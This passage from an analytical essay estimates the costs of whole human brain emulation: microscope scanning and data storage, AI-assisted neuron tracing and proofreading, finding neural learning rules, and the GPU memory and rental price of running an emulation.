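Reagent costs are harder to estimate, and there seems to be no good figure at this scale. Every $1,000 spent per cube on gel, dye and antibodies adds $1.2 billion to the total.

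A standard LICONN microscope would take about nine months to image a cubic millimetre. The faster optics would take about five days, during which the gel must not shrink, warp or fade.

Technicians may not be able to process whole cubic millimetres at all. The LICONN volume was only 22 micrometres thick before expansion, and expansion protocols usually start from slices of 50 to 70 micrometres. If the human brain had to be cut into slices that thin, there would be at least 17 million pieces instead of 1.2 million. Labour costs would rise in proportion, to well over $1 billion, and software would have to match up many more cut surfaces.

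### Storage

At two bytes per voxel, the 10-nanometre electron microscope images would fill about 2.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). LICONN's larger voxels would reduce this to about one zettabyte for a single colour. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for the world's total digital storage in 2025.

Storing the images uncompressed would cost far more than the microscopes. At a typical cloud price of about $20 per terabyte per month, one zettabyte would cost about $240 billion a year.

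The program EM-compressor shrinks electron microscope images of brain tissue by up to 128 times without harming later reconstruction. If fluorescence images compress equally well, one zettabyte would become about 8 exabytes. The cloud bill would fall to around $1.8 billion a year, and buying the hardware might cost $80–400 million at $10–50 per terabyte. Backups would double or triple that.

The data has to be compressed almost as fast as the microscopes produce it. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that scanning a brain in a year at 10 nanometres would produce about 600 terabits a second, or about 5 terabits a second after compression. They point out that experiments at CERN already generate raw data faster than this and filter it immediately. But particle physicists know which collisions are uninteresting, whereas researchers doing early brain scans won't know which details matter. Zanichelli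 and colleagues therefore expect them to need enough raw data to show structures inside the cell, down to the vesicles that hold neurotransmitters.

### Extra molecules and the danger of missing one

Nobody yet knows how many proteins an emulation needs, and the number could change the scan cost more than any of the items above. Researchers have imaged more than 20 proteins in one specimen of mouse brain by repeatedly staining, photographing and washing it. Schons says an accurate model of a neuron's activity might need hundreds of molecular labels.

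If a microscope can record four labels per pass, twenty labels take five passes, which raises the scanning time from 16,000 microscope-years to 80,000. Two hundred labels would take 800,000 microscope-years, nearly as many as LICONN requires today with a standard microscope.

Imaging many of the labels at lower resolution might reduce this, since knowing roughly how much of a protein is at each synapse could be enough. The LICONN researchers also trained software to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the structural image alone, and it was accurate on tissue it had not been trained on. A laboratory could then stain for those proteins in a small sample and infer them elsewhere. Molecules that leave no visible trace in the structure can't be inferred this way, so staining is most needed for them.

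Technicians could go back for a missed molecule only if the scanning method leaves enough of the tissue behind. Some electron microscopes shave or burn off each layer after photographing it, so it can't be examined again. Others collect the sections on tape or wafers, where technicians can stain and image them a second time. Expanded gel also allows repeated staining, provided that the protein survived the chemistry. Keeping 5,000 litres of gel in good condition for some years, in case a molecule was missed, would cost little compared with the scan.

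The other precaution is to rehearse on animals by scanning an animal's brain, then building and testing an emulation from the scan, before anyone scans a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues list a first mouse connectome among projects costing $100 million or more. Rehearsals would be part of F, but they would add to the cost of the first human.

### Barcodes

Some extra labels could save at least as much money as they cost. In protein barcoding, viruses carry genes into the neurons, and each neuron makes its own random combination of marker proteins. Software can then match two fragments of the same cell even if the tissue between them is damaged or missing.

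The research organisation E11 Bio used 18 marker proteins in this way on about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus. Automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with the barcodes than with a single colour. The main benefit is less manual correction after the scan, but barcodes may also reduce the cost of the scan itself. E11 Bio expanded its tissue only fivefold. If barcodes made that sufficient for a whole brain, the volume of gel to image would be about 33 times smaller than at 16-fold expansion, although the repeated rounds of staining would offset part of the saving.

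Zanichelli and colleagues calculate how many protein markers would be needed to tell apart the neurons in a human brain. Twenty-five proteins, each either present or absent, allow 2²⁵ combinations, or about 34 million. Each combination would recur more than 2,000 times among 80 billion neurons, but this causes confusion mainly when two connected neurons share the same combination. The researchers calculate that this would happen to about 10 million neurons, or about 0.01% of the total, and that many of these could be distinguished by their position. By the same reasoning, with 18 proteins, over a billion neurons would share a combination with a neuron they connect to.

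Delivering the genes is the larger problem, because one of the better viruses reaches only 5–20% of brain cells when injected into the bloodstream. Neurons also have to be alive to make the proteins, so the person would need gene therapy throughout the brain some time before death. Barcoding therefore can't be used on brains already in storage, including those of the cryonics patients whom Hanson expected to be among the first uploads.

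### X-rays

X-rays pass through tissue several millimetres thick, so using them would avoid most of the cutting. They also leave the sample available for other methods. A brain scan would use one or more synchrotron beamlines, the stations where experiments take place.

SYNAPSE, a collaboration of about ten synchrotron facilities in the Asia-Pacific region, aims to map a whole human brain at 0.3-micrometre resolution. It has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute, at which scanning a whole brain would take a little over two years. At its next target, 0.2 cubic millimetres a second, the scan would take about ten weeks. This resolution shows cells and long-distance fibres but not synapses, and SYNAPSE has no current plan to image synapses.

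Logan Collins estimated that a synchrotron could scan a human brain in one year, assuming one optimised beamline, 300-nanometre voxels and tissue expanded fourfold to reveal finer detail. Those voxels would be 75 nanometres across in the original tissue, wider than the thinnest axons. Expanding the tissue 16-fold would bring them below 20 nanometres, but the gel would have 64 times the volume it has at fourfold expansion, so the scan would take 64 years on one beamline or one year on 64. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a beamline costs at least $10 million to build initially. At that minimum, 64 beamlines would cost $640 million, less than 16,000 light microscopes would.

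This estimate is speculative. Collins said that tracing might require smaller voxels, better contrast and longer exposures. X-rays have resolved individual synapses, but only in small samples of frozen tissue in radiation-resistant resin. Zanichelli and colleagues consider X-ray methods much less developed than the alternatives, and think these methods need better detectors before they could scan a whole mammalian brain. Existing beamlines are also heavily oversubscribed.

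### Progress on the mouse

Scanning a whole mouse brain at synaptic resolution would be the obvious test of these estimates, but nobody had done it when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in September 2025. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain was one cubic millimetre, and the biggest projects under way aimed at 10 cubic millimetres, 2–3% of the brain. ExA-SPIM has imaged whole mouse brains in about a day per colour, but at a resolution suited to following a few labelled neurons.

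One of these, led by Harvard, had a budget of $33 million to reconstruct and proofread its 10 cubic millimetres of hippocampus, or $3.3 million per cubic millimetre. At that price, a human brain would cost $4 trillion, but the price should fall because pilot projects spend much of their money on developing methods. Changes in funding priorities at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) seem to have disrupted the project in early 2025, though the technical work appears to be continuing without NIH money.

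Schons, writing in 2026, thinks that expansion microscopy, barcodes and better tracing software could make it possible to map a full mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. The NIH programme is slower. It aims to map about a thirtieth of the mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

### Why the estimates differ a thousandfold

| Estimate for one human brain | Total | Per cubic millimetre |
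|---|---|---|
| McIntyre, 2023, in Foresight Institute's report | Under $100 million | Under $83 |
| Expansion microscopy with fast optics, microscopes only | $2.8–4 billion | $2,300–3,300 |
| Electron microscopy, low-end equipment price | About $100 billion | About $83,000 |
| Schons, first brain | About $100 billion | About $83,000 |
| Schons, later brains | Tens of billions | Tens of thousands of dollars |

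McIntyre's figure was for scanning every synapse within a year, but the published summary of his talk doesn't break down the cost or specify a microscope. His budget would buy 400 to 570 machines at the price of an ExA-SPIM, with nothing left over for tissue, staff or storage. To finish in a year at LICONN's resolution, each machine would have to be 28 to 40 times faster than ExA-SPIM is now. Such a scan is physically possible, and a very good X-ray beamline might come close, but without a method to support it, the figure is better read as a hope than as an estimate.

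The $2.8–4 billion figure covers only the microscopes and is based on a design that nobody has built. A manufacturer that made thousands of identical machines might get the parts for $50,000 to $100,000 per machine, which would reduce the equipment cost further, to $0.8–1.6 billion.

A comparison with the mouse suggests that this estimate leaves out much of the cost. By the same arithmetic, seven of these microscopes could image a whole mouse brain in a year, for less than $2 million in equipment. Schons expects a first mouse connectome made with the same technology to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Part of the difference is the computing needed to trace the neurons, which belongs under model-building cost. The rest must be development, tissue processing, and slower or more expensive imaging than the simple calculation allows for.

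Schons gets his human figure by multiplying the mouse figure by 1,000. He assumes current prices for microscopes and storage, and that software will do nearly all the proofreading. The ratio of brain volumes is closer to 2,400, so his multiplier is low, at least for imaging. But some of the cost of a first mouse brain is one-time development, which shouldn't be multiplied. His estimate agrees fairly well with the trend in connectome costs, which Zanichelli and colleagues project will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $86 billion, including tracing.

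In the same essay, Schons estimates that the first complete human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars, which is less than the connectome alone would cost at today's prices. The emulation estimate can be right only if scanning first becomes several times cheaper.

A reasonable range for the first S in the break-even formula is therefore from several billion dollars, if fast optics work on highly expanded tissue, to about $100 billion, if progress is disappointing. Electron microscopy could cost more, but then probably nobody would choose it.

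### The second brain

Schons expects the first brain to cost more to scan than later ones, mainly because the first scan's cost includes equipment, such as microscopes, that can be reused. Later scans require spending on tissue processing, storage and computing.

In the fast-optics case, suppose 16,000 machines last five years and together scan one brain a year. Each brain's share of the purchase price would be $560–800 million. Technicians would add $100–170 million, and a single compressed copy of the images would add $80–400 million. A later brain would therefore cost roughly $0.7–1.4 billion, plus reagents and maintenance. This is far below Schons's figure of tens of billions, for the same reasons that the first brain's cost is.

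An employer who needs to copy only one brain (b = 1) benefits little from cheaper second scans. That one scan has to cover the whole cost of the equipment, unless other customers are waiting to use it. The fall in price matters more to people who want to be uploaded themselves.

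## What it costs to turn a scan into a working model

Turning a finished scan into a working model takes two more steps. Software and people have to trace the neurons through the scan's images, and researchers have to find the rules by which those neurons act, which is called functionalization. Most of the money in past projects went to tracing, which would cost roughly $100 billion to $1 trillion for a human brain with today's best software. Nobody knows how many measurements functionalization needs, so it might be much cheaper than tracing, or it might be the harder job.

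### How software traces neurons, and how it fails

Segmentation software assigns voxels to cells. A common type, the flood-filling network, is a neural network that starts at a single point in the image and finds all the other points that belong to the same object. Other software then joins the fragments into whole neurons.

Proofreaders look for split errors, where the software has broken one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, where it has fused two into one. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (2026) tests AI models on both kinds of error with yes-or-no questions. For split errors, the model must decide whether two adjoining segments, tinted red and blue, are parts of one neuron. For merge errors, it must decide whether one red segment is a single cell.

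Either mistake would damage an emulation. After a split, the synapses on the lost piece aren't attached to any known neuron, so their signals go nowhere. After a merge, signals pass between cells that may not have been connected in the living brain. Merges are also hard to repair, because someone has to decide where to cut and which branches belong to which cell. According to *ContactCut* (2026), software has matched people at spotting false merges, but nobody has shown that it can correct them as well as people do.

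Even very accurate software makes too many mistakes, because axons are so long. An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images at 20-nanometre spacing. Suppose the software loses its way only once in 100,000 images. Its chance of following the whole axon correctly is then

(1 − 1/100,000)^50,000 ≈ 61%

For an axon one centimetre long, the chance is below 1%. Many axons in the human brain are longer than that.

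### Why correction dominated past budgets

Schons says a proofreader needs 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron, but 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches. At 25 minutes each, proofreading the 140,000 neurons of a fly brain takes about 29 person-years. *Probe-EM* (2026) gives a similar figure of tens of person-years for one fly.

The Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Proofreading would therefore make up at least 96% of the two costs combined. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise put manual proofreading at over 95% of the total cost of connectomes made with electron microscopes.

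The human evidence comes from a single sample of about one cubic millimetre, taken during epilepsy surgery. Google used thousands of its own AI chips to segment it and identified about 16,000 cells, but the original release included only 104 proofread ones. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours proofreading each neuron. A complete human neuron would probably take much longer, because the sample was only 170 micrometres thick and most of the longer fibres extended beyond it.

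The cost per neuron has nevertheless fallen a long way. The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100. (Schons gives fruit flies as the example, while Zanichelli and colleagues give larval zebrafish.) For rodents, Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron. At that price, a human brain would cost

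86 billion neurons × $1,000 per neuron = $86 trillion

This is about three quarters of what the world economy produces in a year.

This estimate is also probably too high. Wellcome's estimate works out at only $100–300 per mouse neuron, perhaps because 40 hours is typical of large neurons, not average ones. About 69 billion of the 86 billion human neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Most of those are granule cells, which are tiny and have a few short dendrites, the branches that receive signals. They should need less work than a large cortical neuron, though their thin, tightly bundled axons are easy to confuse. Even if the neurons in the cerebellum cost nothing, the other 17 billion would cost $17 trillion at $1,000 each.

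### What PATHFINDER changes

In 2025, Google Research and its partners released PATHFINDER, an AI system that proposes ways to join fragments and scores whether the result is shaped like a real neuron. It learned those shapes from thousands of reconstructions that people had checked. Its developers found that it made about a tenth as many errors as the previous best method on axons in a sample of mouse cortex. They calculated that proofreaders could work up to 84 times faster (Schons rounds this to 80) than earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain had assumed.

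An 80-fold saving reduces $86 trillion to about $1.1 trillion. One can check this figure without using a price per neuron. According to Schons, PATHFINDER allows about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue to be proofread per hour. If this means an hour of a person's time, one cubic millimetre takes about 14,900 hours, and a human brain takes

1.2 million mm³ × 14,900 hours per mm³ ≈ 18 billion hours, or about 9 million person-years

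At $100,000 per person-year, that is $900 billion.

An improvement to PATHFINDER suggests that an hour of a person's time is the right reading. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes MoGen, a model trained on 1,795 checked mouse axons to generate artificial neuron shapes. Experts could not tell its output from real fragments. Adding the artificial shapes to PATHFINDER's training data reduced errors by 4.4%, which Januszewski and Rieger say would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. If proofreading time is proportional to errors, the whole mouse brain would take about 3,600 person-years, close to the 3,700 calculated from tissue volume.

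Wellcome's estimate leads to a lower figure. An 84-fold saving would cut the cost of proofreading a mouse brain to $83–250 million, about as much as imaging it. At the same cost per neuron, proofreading a human brain would cost $100–310 billion. So $1 trillion is a fair estimate if wages are high, and $100 billion is possible if wages are low and human neurons are no harder to trace than mouse neurons.

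Both figures depend on PATHFINDER working equally well throughout a human brain. Its developers measured the gain on electron microscope images of mouse cortex, but the cheapest plausible scan would use expansion microscopy. Barcodes might help with that kind of scan.

### How far automation has to go

Schons calculates that a human connectome would have to cost about $0.01 per neuron, including imaging, to fit a budget of $1 billion. A proofreader paid $50 an hour earns that much in 0.7 seconds, so people could check samples of the software's work but not every neuron.

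Most tools save much less than PATHFINDER. *Probe-EM* reports a 33.4% reduction in manual proofreading time on its test data. For *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a model on past corrections to the male fruit fly's connectome. On one proofreading task, they could get 90% of the benefit for 20% of the cost. They also automatically attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, a job that would have taken a person four years, but this raised the share of connections assigned to proofread neurons by only 1.3 percentage points.

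These results suggest that the last part of a connectome is expensive for what it adds. An emulation that could work with 10% of its connections missing might cost far less than one that needed nearly all of them. Nobody has tested how many connections a large brain model can work without, and the number may depend on which ones are missing.

Schons estimates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion. That estimate assumes proofreading will be solved, which he reports many experts expect in the near term. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain announced a complete map of the male fly's 166,000 neurons in September 2026, but they say that checking and annotating a fly brain still takes years of human effort.

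If AGI comes first, it could do the proofreading. Eighteen billion hours of work would cost $18 billion if the AI cost $1 an hour to run, or $1.8 billion at ten cents an hour. Cheap AGI would therefore make emulations much cheaper to build, but would also make it harder for them to compete for work.

### Why a wiring diagram can't run by itself

A perfect connectome still lacks most of the numbers that a model needs. In the simplest common model of a neuron, the voltage V changes according to

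τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + Σ wⱼ · xⱼ(t)

where V₀ is the neuron's resting voltage, τ sets how quickly it returns to rest, xⱼ(t) is the signal arriving from neuron j, and wⱼ is the strength of that connection. The neuron fires when V reaches a threshold. The connectome shows which of the wⱼ are not zero, and the size of a synapse gives a rough idea of its strength. But it doesn't give τ or the threshold, and someone has to work out from the chemistry whether each connection excites or inhibits.

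In a living brain, synapse strengths also change, so an emulation that learns needs a second set of rules for how each strength wⱼ depends on past activity and on the chemicals around the synapse. These changes happen on very different timescales.

| Process | Timescale | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Firing in response to input | Milliseconds | Well-tested equations, but no agreement on how much detail is enough |
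| Short-term plasticity, in which use briefly strengthens or weakens a synapse | Up to seconds | Less well understood than firing, but workable models exist |
| Long-term plasticity, which stores much of what people learn | Minutes to hours | Models fit particular laboratory experiments and may not hold in ordinary life |
| Structural plasticity, in which synapses form and disappear | Days to weeks | Researchers can't reliably follow it |

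Slow processes in the brain are hard to study because mapping destroys the tissue, so researchers can't check the same tissue a day later to see what changed. They can observe the same neurons repeatedly in a dish, but a dish lacks the activity and chemistry of a normal brain.

Drugs, hormones, sleep and stress all affect learning through chemistry that standard plasticity models leave out. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might behave normally at first and then drift, somewhat as a person's character can change after years on a drug. An employer would notice the drift only after the emulation had worked for some time, so a brief test would offer little reassurance.

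Instead of measuring the parameters, builders could try recording a living brain and adjusting the model until its activity matches. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that this often fails because different circuits can produce the same activity, so many sets of parameters fit the same recording. Experimenters can narrow the choice by interfering with the brain, for example with optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically altered neurons on or off. Stimulating one neuron while recording another shows whether the first influences the second.

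This isn't currently possible at the scale of single neurons in a living human brain. Surgeons can insert a probe that records up to about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Researchers can also interfere with neurons in slices of tissue removed during surgery, but a slice can't show how the whole brain behaves.

### Worms, flies and fish

A wiring diagram has not been enough to emulate even the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Researchers have had its connectome for four decades. BAAIWorm, one of the most advanced worm models, puts a simulated nervous system into a simulated body and reproduces basic movements. But its synapses are fixed, so it can't learn, and it isn't a copy of any individual worm.

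Schons thinks critics of emulation give too much weight to the worm. Although the animal is small, its neurons are hard to record because its head swings nearly twice its own width every second. The best recordings cover about half the neurons of a worm held still, and less than a third when it moves freely. But this supports the critics on the narrower point that a connectome without good recordings has not been enough to build a working model.

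Evidence from the fruit fly is more encouraging. In 2024, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model with the measured wiring of all 140,000 neurons in a fly's brain. They sent simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons and let the activity spread. Each model neuron's firing rate depended on its inputs and on the strength and type (excitatory or inhibitory) of its connections. The activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced parts of feeding and grooming.

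So measured wiring and very simple neurons can explain much of a short, largely innate response. But most of the model brain was silent during the feeding test, and the model did not fly, court, sing or learn. The model provides some evidence that the fast rules can be simple, but none about the slow ones. Eon Systems' simulated fly doesn't provide that missing evidence, since its behaviour came partly from the company's engineers.

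Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can record activity across most of a living fish's brain and then scan the same brain. Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one fish as it responded to a series of tests, and then imaged its brain with an electron microscope. Schons says this project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, but he expects later ones to be much cheaper. Januszewski and Jain say a preliminary version of a dataset combining brain activity and structure from one fish is now public.

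Existing zebrafish models cover particular abilities. One kind uses wiring data to predict how the brain holds the eyes in position. Another has a simulated body and reproduces how the fish swims along with a moving background. Neither comes close to reproducing a fish's full behaviour.

Januszewski and Jain describe a recent study, led by Columbia University, of an elephantnose fish circuit that predicts incoming sensations. The researchers combined the circuit's connectome with other information to build what Januszewski and Jain call the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. This is a good sign for functionalization, though the circuit is a small part of the hindbrain, and the connectome alone was not enough there either.

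For mice, Schons says there are only models of brain regions, such as a column of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex. Coarse measurements can be a misleading test of a model, because a model with largely invented synapses can match a brain scan quite closely. Researchers at Fudan University in China built a human-scale model without a synaptic map, inferring the wiring from MRI and other scans. They then adjusted the parameters until the simulated signals resembled a real person's brain scan. The correlation reached 0.75 across the cortex, and above 0.98 in the regions that received the input.

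### The price of finding the rules

Researchers could measure the rules by growing neurons of a known type from stem cells for one to three months, stimulating them in a chosen way, preserving them at a chosen moment, and recording which molecules had changed and where. The final step destroys the cells, so each experiment gives one data point. At large scale, materials and microscope time would cost perhaps $30–100 per measurement, excluding equipment.

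On a rough costing, a million measurements (10⁶) would cost about $100 million and a hundred million (10⁸) about $5–10 billion. The number needed is unknown, and small changes in assumptions alter it enormously. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that there are 1,000 types of neuron, and that researchers test each in 10 chemical conditions, with 20 patterns of stimulation, at 5 points in time, with 10 repeats:

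1,000 × 10 × 20 × 5 × 10 = 10 million measurements

Ten million measurements of how synapses change would cost about $0.5–1 billion. But the way a synapse changes may depend on the types of both neurons it connects. Testing every pair of types would take 1,000 times as many measurements, or 10 billion, and the cost would approach $1 trillion. Researchers could skip most of the pairs, because many never connect and many types probably follow similar rules. The main uncertainty is how many they could skip.

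The alternative is to simulate the molecules in a synapse and derive the rules from physics and chemistry. With current algorithms, each simulated measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, so a million would cost at least $30 billion. Better algorithms could lower that cost, and simulations let researchers inspect every molecule at every moment without destroying anything.

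Whichever way researchers find the rules, they need animal emulations to test them. Schons estimates that a serious attempt to emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost about $100 million, and that a first convincing mouse emulation would then cost about $1 billion. He warns that the mouse emulation could easily cost ten times as much.

### Costs paid once and costs paid for every brain

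The experiments, animal work and tracing software mostly count toward F, the research cost that the field pays once. Running the software on a new brain, correcting its errors, and estimating the parameters of that brain's neurons count toward M, the cost of building a model of one brain.

| Work | Who pays | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the rules by experiment | The field, mostly once | $100 million for 10⁶ measurements, $5–10 billion for 10⁸ |
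| Emulating a small animal and then a mouse | The field, once | About $1.1 billion, possibly ten times more |
| Proofreading with present software | Each human brain | $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| Proofreading by AI at $1 an hour | Each human brain | About $18 billion |
| Fitting and testing the finished model | Each human brain | No good estimate |

Proofreading is the largest cost unless software or cheap AI does it instead. Once that happens, M could fall to a small fraction of its present level, and functionalization might become the largest cost if it needs hundreds of millions of measurements.

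Testing could also be expensive. Checking whether an emulation learns and stays in character over several months means running it for several months. At the run cost of around $40,000 an hour mentioned earlier, 1,000 hours of tests would cost $40 million. The builders would also need a baseline, such as extensive records of the person's behaviour before the scan.

Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because builders will have to combine data from many individuals to set the parameters. His estimate of tens of billions of dollars for a first human emulation doesn't cover copying an individual's memories and personality.

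### Is model building like training an AI?

If Cannell's "imaging" means producing a software copy of a brain, his comparison with AI training has some merit, because both processes produce a long list of parameters that a computer can run. Schons estimates that leading AI models in late 2025 had about a trillion parameters. A human brain with 10,000 parameters per neuron would have 860 trillion.

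Builders of brain models increasingly fit their simulated neurons to recordings with the same mathematics that AI developers use to train models. An AI developer starts with random parameters, compares the model's output with the desired output, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

An AI developer can accept any parameters that make the system perform well. If a billion different sets of parameters give equally good answers, it doesn't matter which one training finds. But an emulation needs parameters close to those of the original brain. Two models that match the same recording may respond differently to a new situation, or learn different things from it, and then at most one of them is a good copy. The ambiguity that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is therefore much more serious for emulation than for AI.

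AI developers can also test their systems cheaply, because comparing a language model's predictions with the actual next words of a text billions of times requires no laboratory work. For a brain emulation, each new piece of evidence may require an animal, a microscope or a dish of neurons that took months to grow. More computing can't replace this evidence until researchers can simulate the brain's molecules accurately and cheaply.

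The most basic difference is that AI developers choose the rule that adjusts their model's parameters, while emulation builders have to discover the rule by which the brain's synapses change. AI developers spend their training budget on finding good parameter values. A brain scan may supply many of these values, since the synapses already hold what the person has learned, but without the learning rule the emulation can't learn on the job. An AI company can sell a model whose parameters stay fixed, because it can train a better one later by a method it already has. An emulation company without the brain's learning rule could sell only emulations whose synapses stay fixed, and scanning more brains would not by itself provide the rule.

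## What it costs to run an emulation

Running a human emulation at normal speed would take roughly 10,000 to 40,000 of the chips that AI companies use. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, with the $40,000 used in earlier sections as the central estimate. Most of the expense is for memory, because a few thousand chips could do the arithmetic, but holding the current state of every synapse takes far more.

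The estimated cost of running an emulation depends on its level of biological detail. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the 2008 roadmap's estimates ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second). They worked out two cases of their own, and the estimate below starts from the more detailed one.

### The arithmetic

In this case each neuron has five compartments, with equations for how the ion channels in each compartment open and close as the voltage changes. Each synapse has a stock of transmitter that runs down with use and then recovers, which models short-term plasticity but not long-term learning. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so each second of brain time takes 10,000 steps.

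The data files that accompany the report by Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at 3.45 million FLOP/s per neuron and 80,000 FLOP/s per synapse. For a human brain, that gives

86 billion neurons × 3.45 million FLOP/s ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

170 trillion synapses × 80,000 FLOP/s ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it. A synapse needs only eight operations per step, compared with 345 for a neuron, but there are about 2,000 synapses for every neuron. The count of 170 trillion synapses may also be too low. Schons's remarks implied 260 to 520 trillion, which would make the computing requirements for synapses in this section 1.5 to 3 times higher.

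The usual unit for this much computing is the Nvidia H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Its peak speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but only for multiplying dense matrices, which is most of what AI models do. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a human emulation within the capabilities of xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That comparison is too generous because the brain's wiring is sparse and irregular, so an emulation would have to use the chip's general-purpose circuits, which run at about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. At that speed, the arithmetic alone would require about 200,000 H100s.

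Moving the data is harder still. If the software keeps 16 bytes for each synapse and reads them at every step, it reads 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second. One H100 can read about 3 × 10¹² bytes a second, so the emulation would need nine million of them. Reusing data might reduce that tenfold, to 900,000.

### Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives

Nearly all of this work is unnecessary. If neurons fire about once a second on average, a typical synapse has nothing to do in 9,999 steps out of 10,000. Its variables just drift back towards their resting values, and a simple formula describes the drift. If a variable had the value x(s) at time s and returns to its resting value x₀ with time constant τ, its value at a later time t is

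x(t) = x₀ + (x(s) − x₀) · e^(−(t − s)/τ)

An event-driven simulation takes advantage of this. The computer ignores a synapse until a spike arrives, uses the formula to bring its variables up to date, and then applies the effect of the new spike. This takes about 100 operations per spike, mostly to calculate exponentials. At one spike a second, all the synapses together need

170 trillion synapses × 100 FLOP/s ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

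which is 800 times less than before. Neurons don't get cheaper, because their voltages change continuously and the computer still has to follow them step by step. The total therefore falls about 44-fold, to 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the saving in this case as several orders of magnitude, but by their own cost per neuron it can't exceed about 47-fold.

Memory traffic falls even further. If the chip moves 64 bytes each time a spike reaches a synapse, the total is about 11 petabytes a second (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). About 3,600 H100s could supply that at full speed. But the synapses are scattered through memory, and scattered access might reach only 10–30% of full speed, which would raise the number of H100s to 12,000–36,000.

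| Resource | H100s needed, updating every synapse at every step | H100s needed, event-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | About 200,000 | About 5,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | About 9 million | 12,000–36,000 |
| Memory capacity | 34,000 | 34,000 |

The memory capacity required stays the same because an idle synapse takes up as much space as an active one. Capacity therefore becomes the main limit, though not by much. If neurons averaged three spikes a second, bandwidth would be the main limit again.

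Event-driven simulation also needs software that mostly doesn't exist yet for GPUs. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the savings shrink in busy, densely connected networks, where tracking so many events adds substantial work. Some chips are designed for event-driven simulation, including those in Intel's Hala Point system, which holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 such systems could hold as many neurons as a human brain, but matching its synapses would take more than 1,300.

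### How many chips the memory fills

The figure of 34,000 H100s is for an emulation that can't form lasting memories. To learn, the emulation has to store more for each synapse, such as its calcium level and a trace of its recent activity. This might double the storage to 32 bytes per synapse. Using 16-bit numbers where possible would reduce that to about 21 bytes, or 3.5 petabytes for the whole brain, which would fill about 44,000 H100s. If the learning variables need full precision, the emulation would need closer to 56,000 H100s.

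Builders could get well below 40,000 chips only by leaving synapses out. The central estimate of 20,000 H100s, which hold 1.6 petabytes, assumes that builders can discard slightly more than half of all synapses, and the low estimate of 10,000 assumes more than three quarters. Many synapses are weak, and deleting the weakest might do little harm. But nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still behave properly after losing so many, and weak synapses may hold some of what a particular person has learned. The upper end of the range is therefore better supported than the middle. Schons says that even a human simulation with the simplest possible neurons would require 20,000 GPUs, which would spend most of their time moving data.

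### The price of an hour

At $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 H100s cost $40,000 an hour. A year of continuous running costs

$40,000 per hour × 8,760 hours ≈ $350 million

Two dollars an hour was a fair price for an H100 at the start of 2026, but rents have risen since. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) (roughly, "What GPU depreciation?"), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites data from the firm Silicon Data showing the H100's rent rising from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 in August. Two reports from October use data from another firm, Ornn Data, but disagree about the increase since January. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35%, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) ("AI is bringing old Nvidia graphics cards back into service") gives 54%. Those increases would raise a $2 rent to about $2.70 and $3.10, respectively.

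Prices also vary by seller and contract. According to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* reports that a buyer in Beijing was offering 88,000 yuan a month per H100 machine that October. If each machine has eight chips, that is about 15 yuan, or a little over $2, per chip-hour.

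At $3, the central estimate becomes $60,000 an hour, or about $525 million a year, and the full range becomes $30,000 to $120,000 an hour. AI systems run on the same chips, so r rises too.

Because memory is the main limit, Nvidia's newer B300 is a better chip to rent than the H100. Nebius charges $9.50 an hour for a B300 with 288 gigabytes of memory, which is 3.3 cents per gigabyte, compared with 5.6 cents on an H100. At those prices, the 1.6 petabytes of memory in the central estimate would cost about $53,000 an hour on 5,600 B300s, compared with $90,000 on 20,000 H100s.

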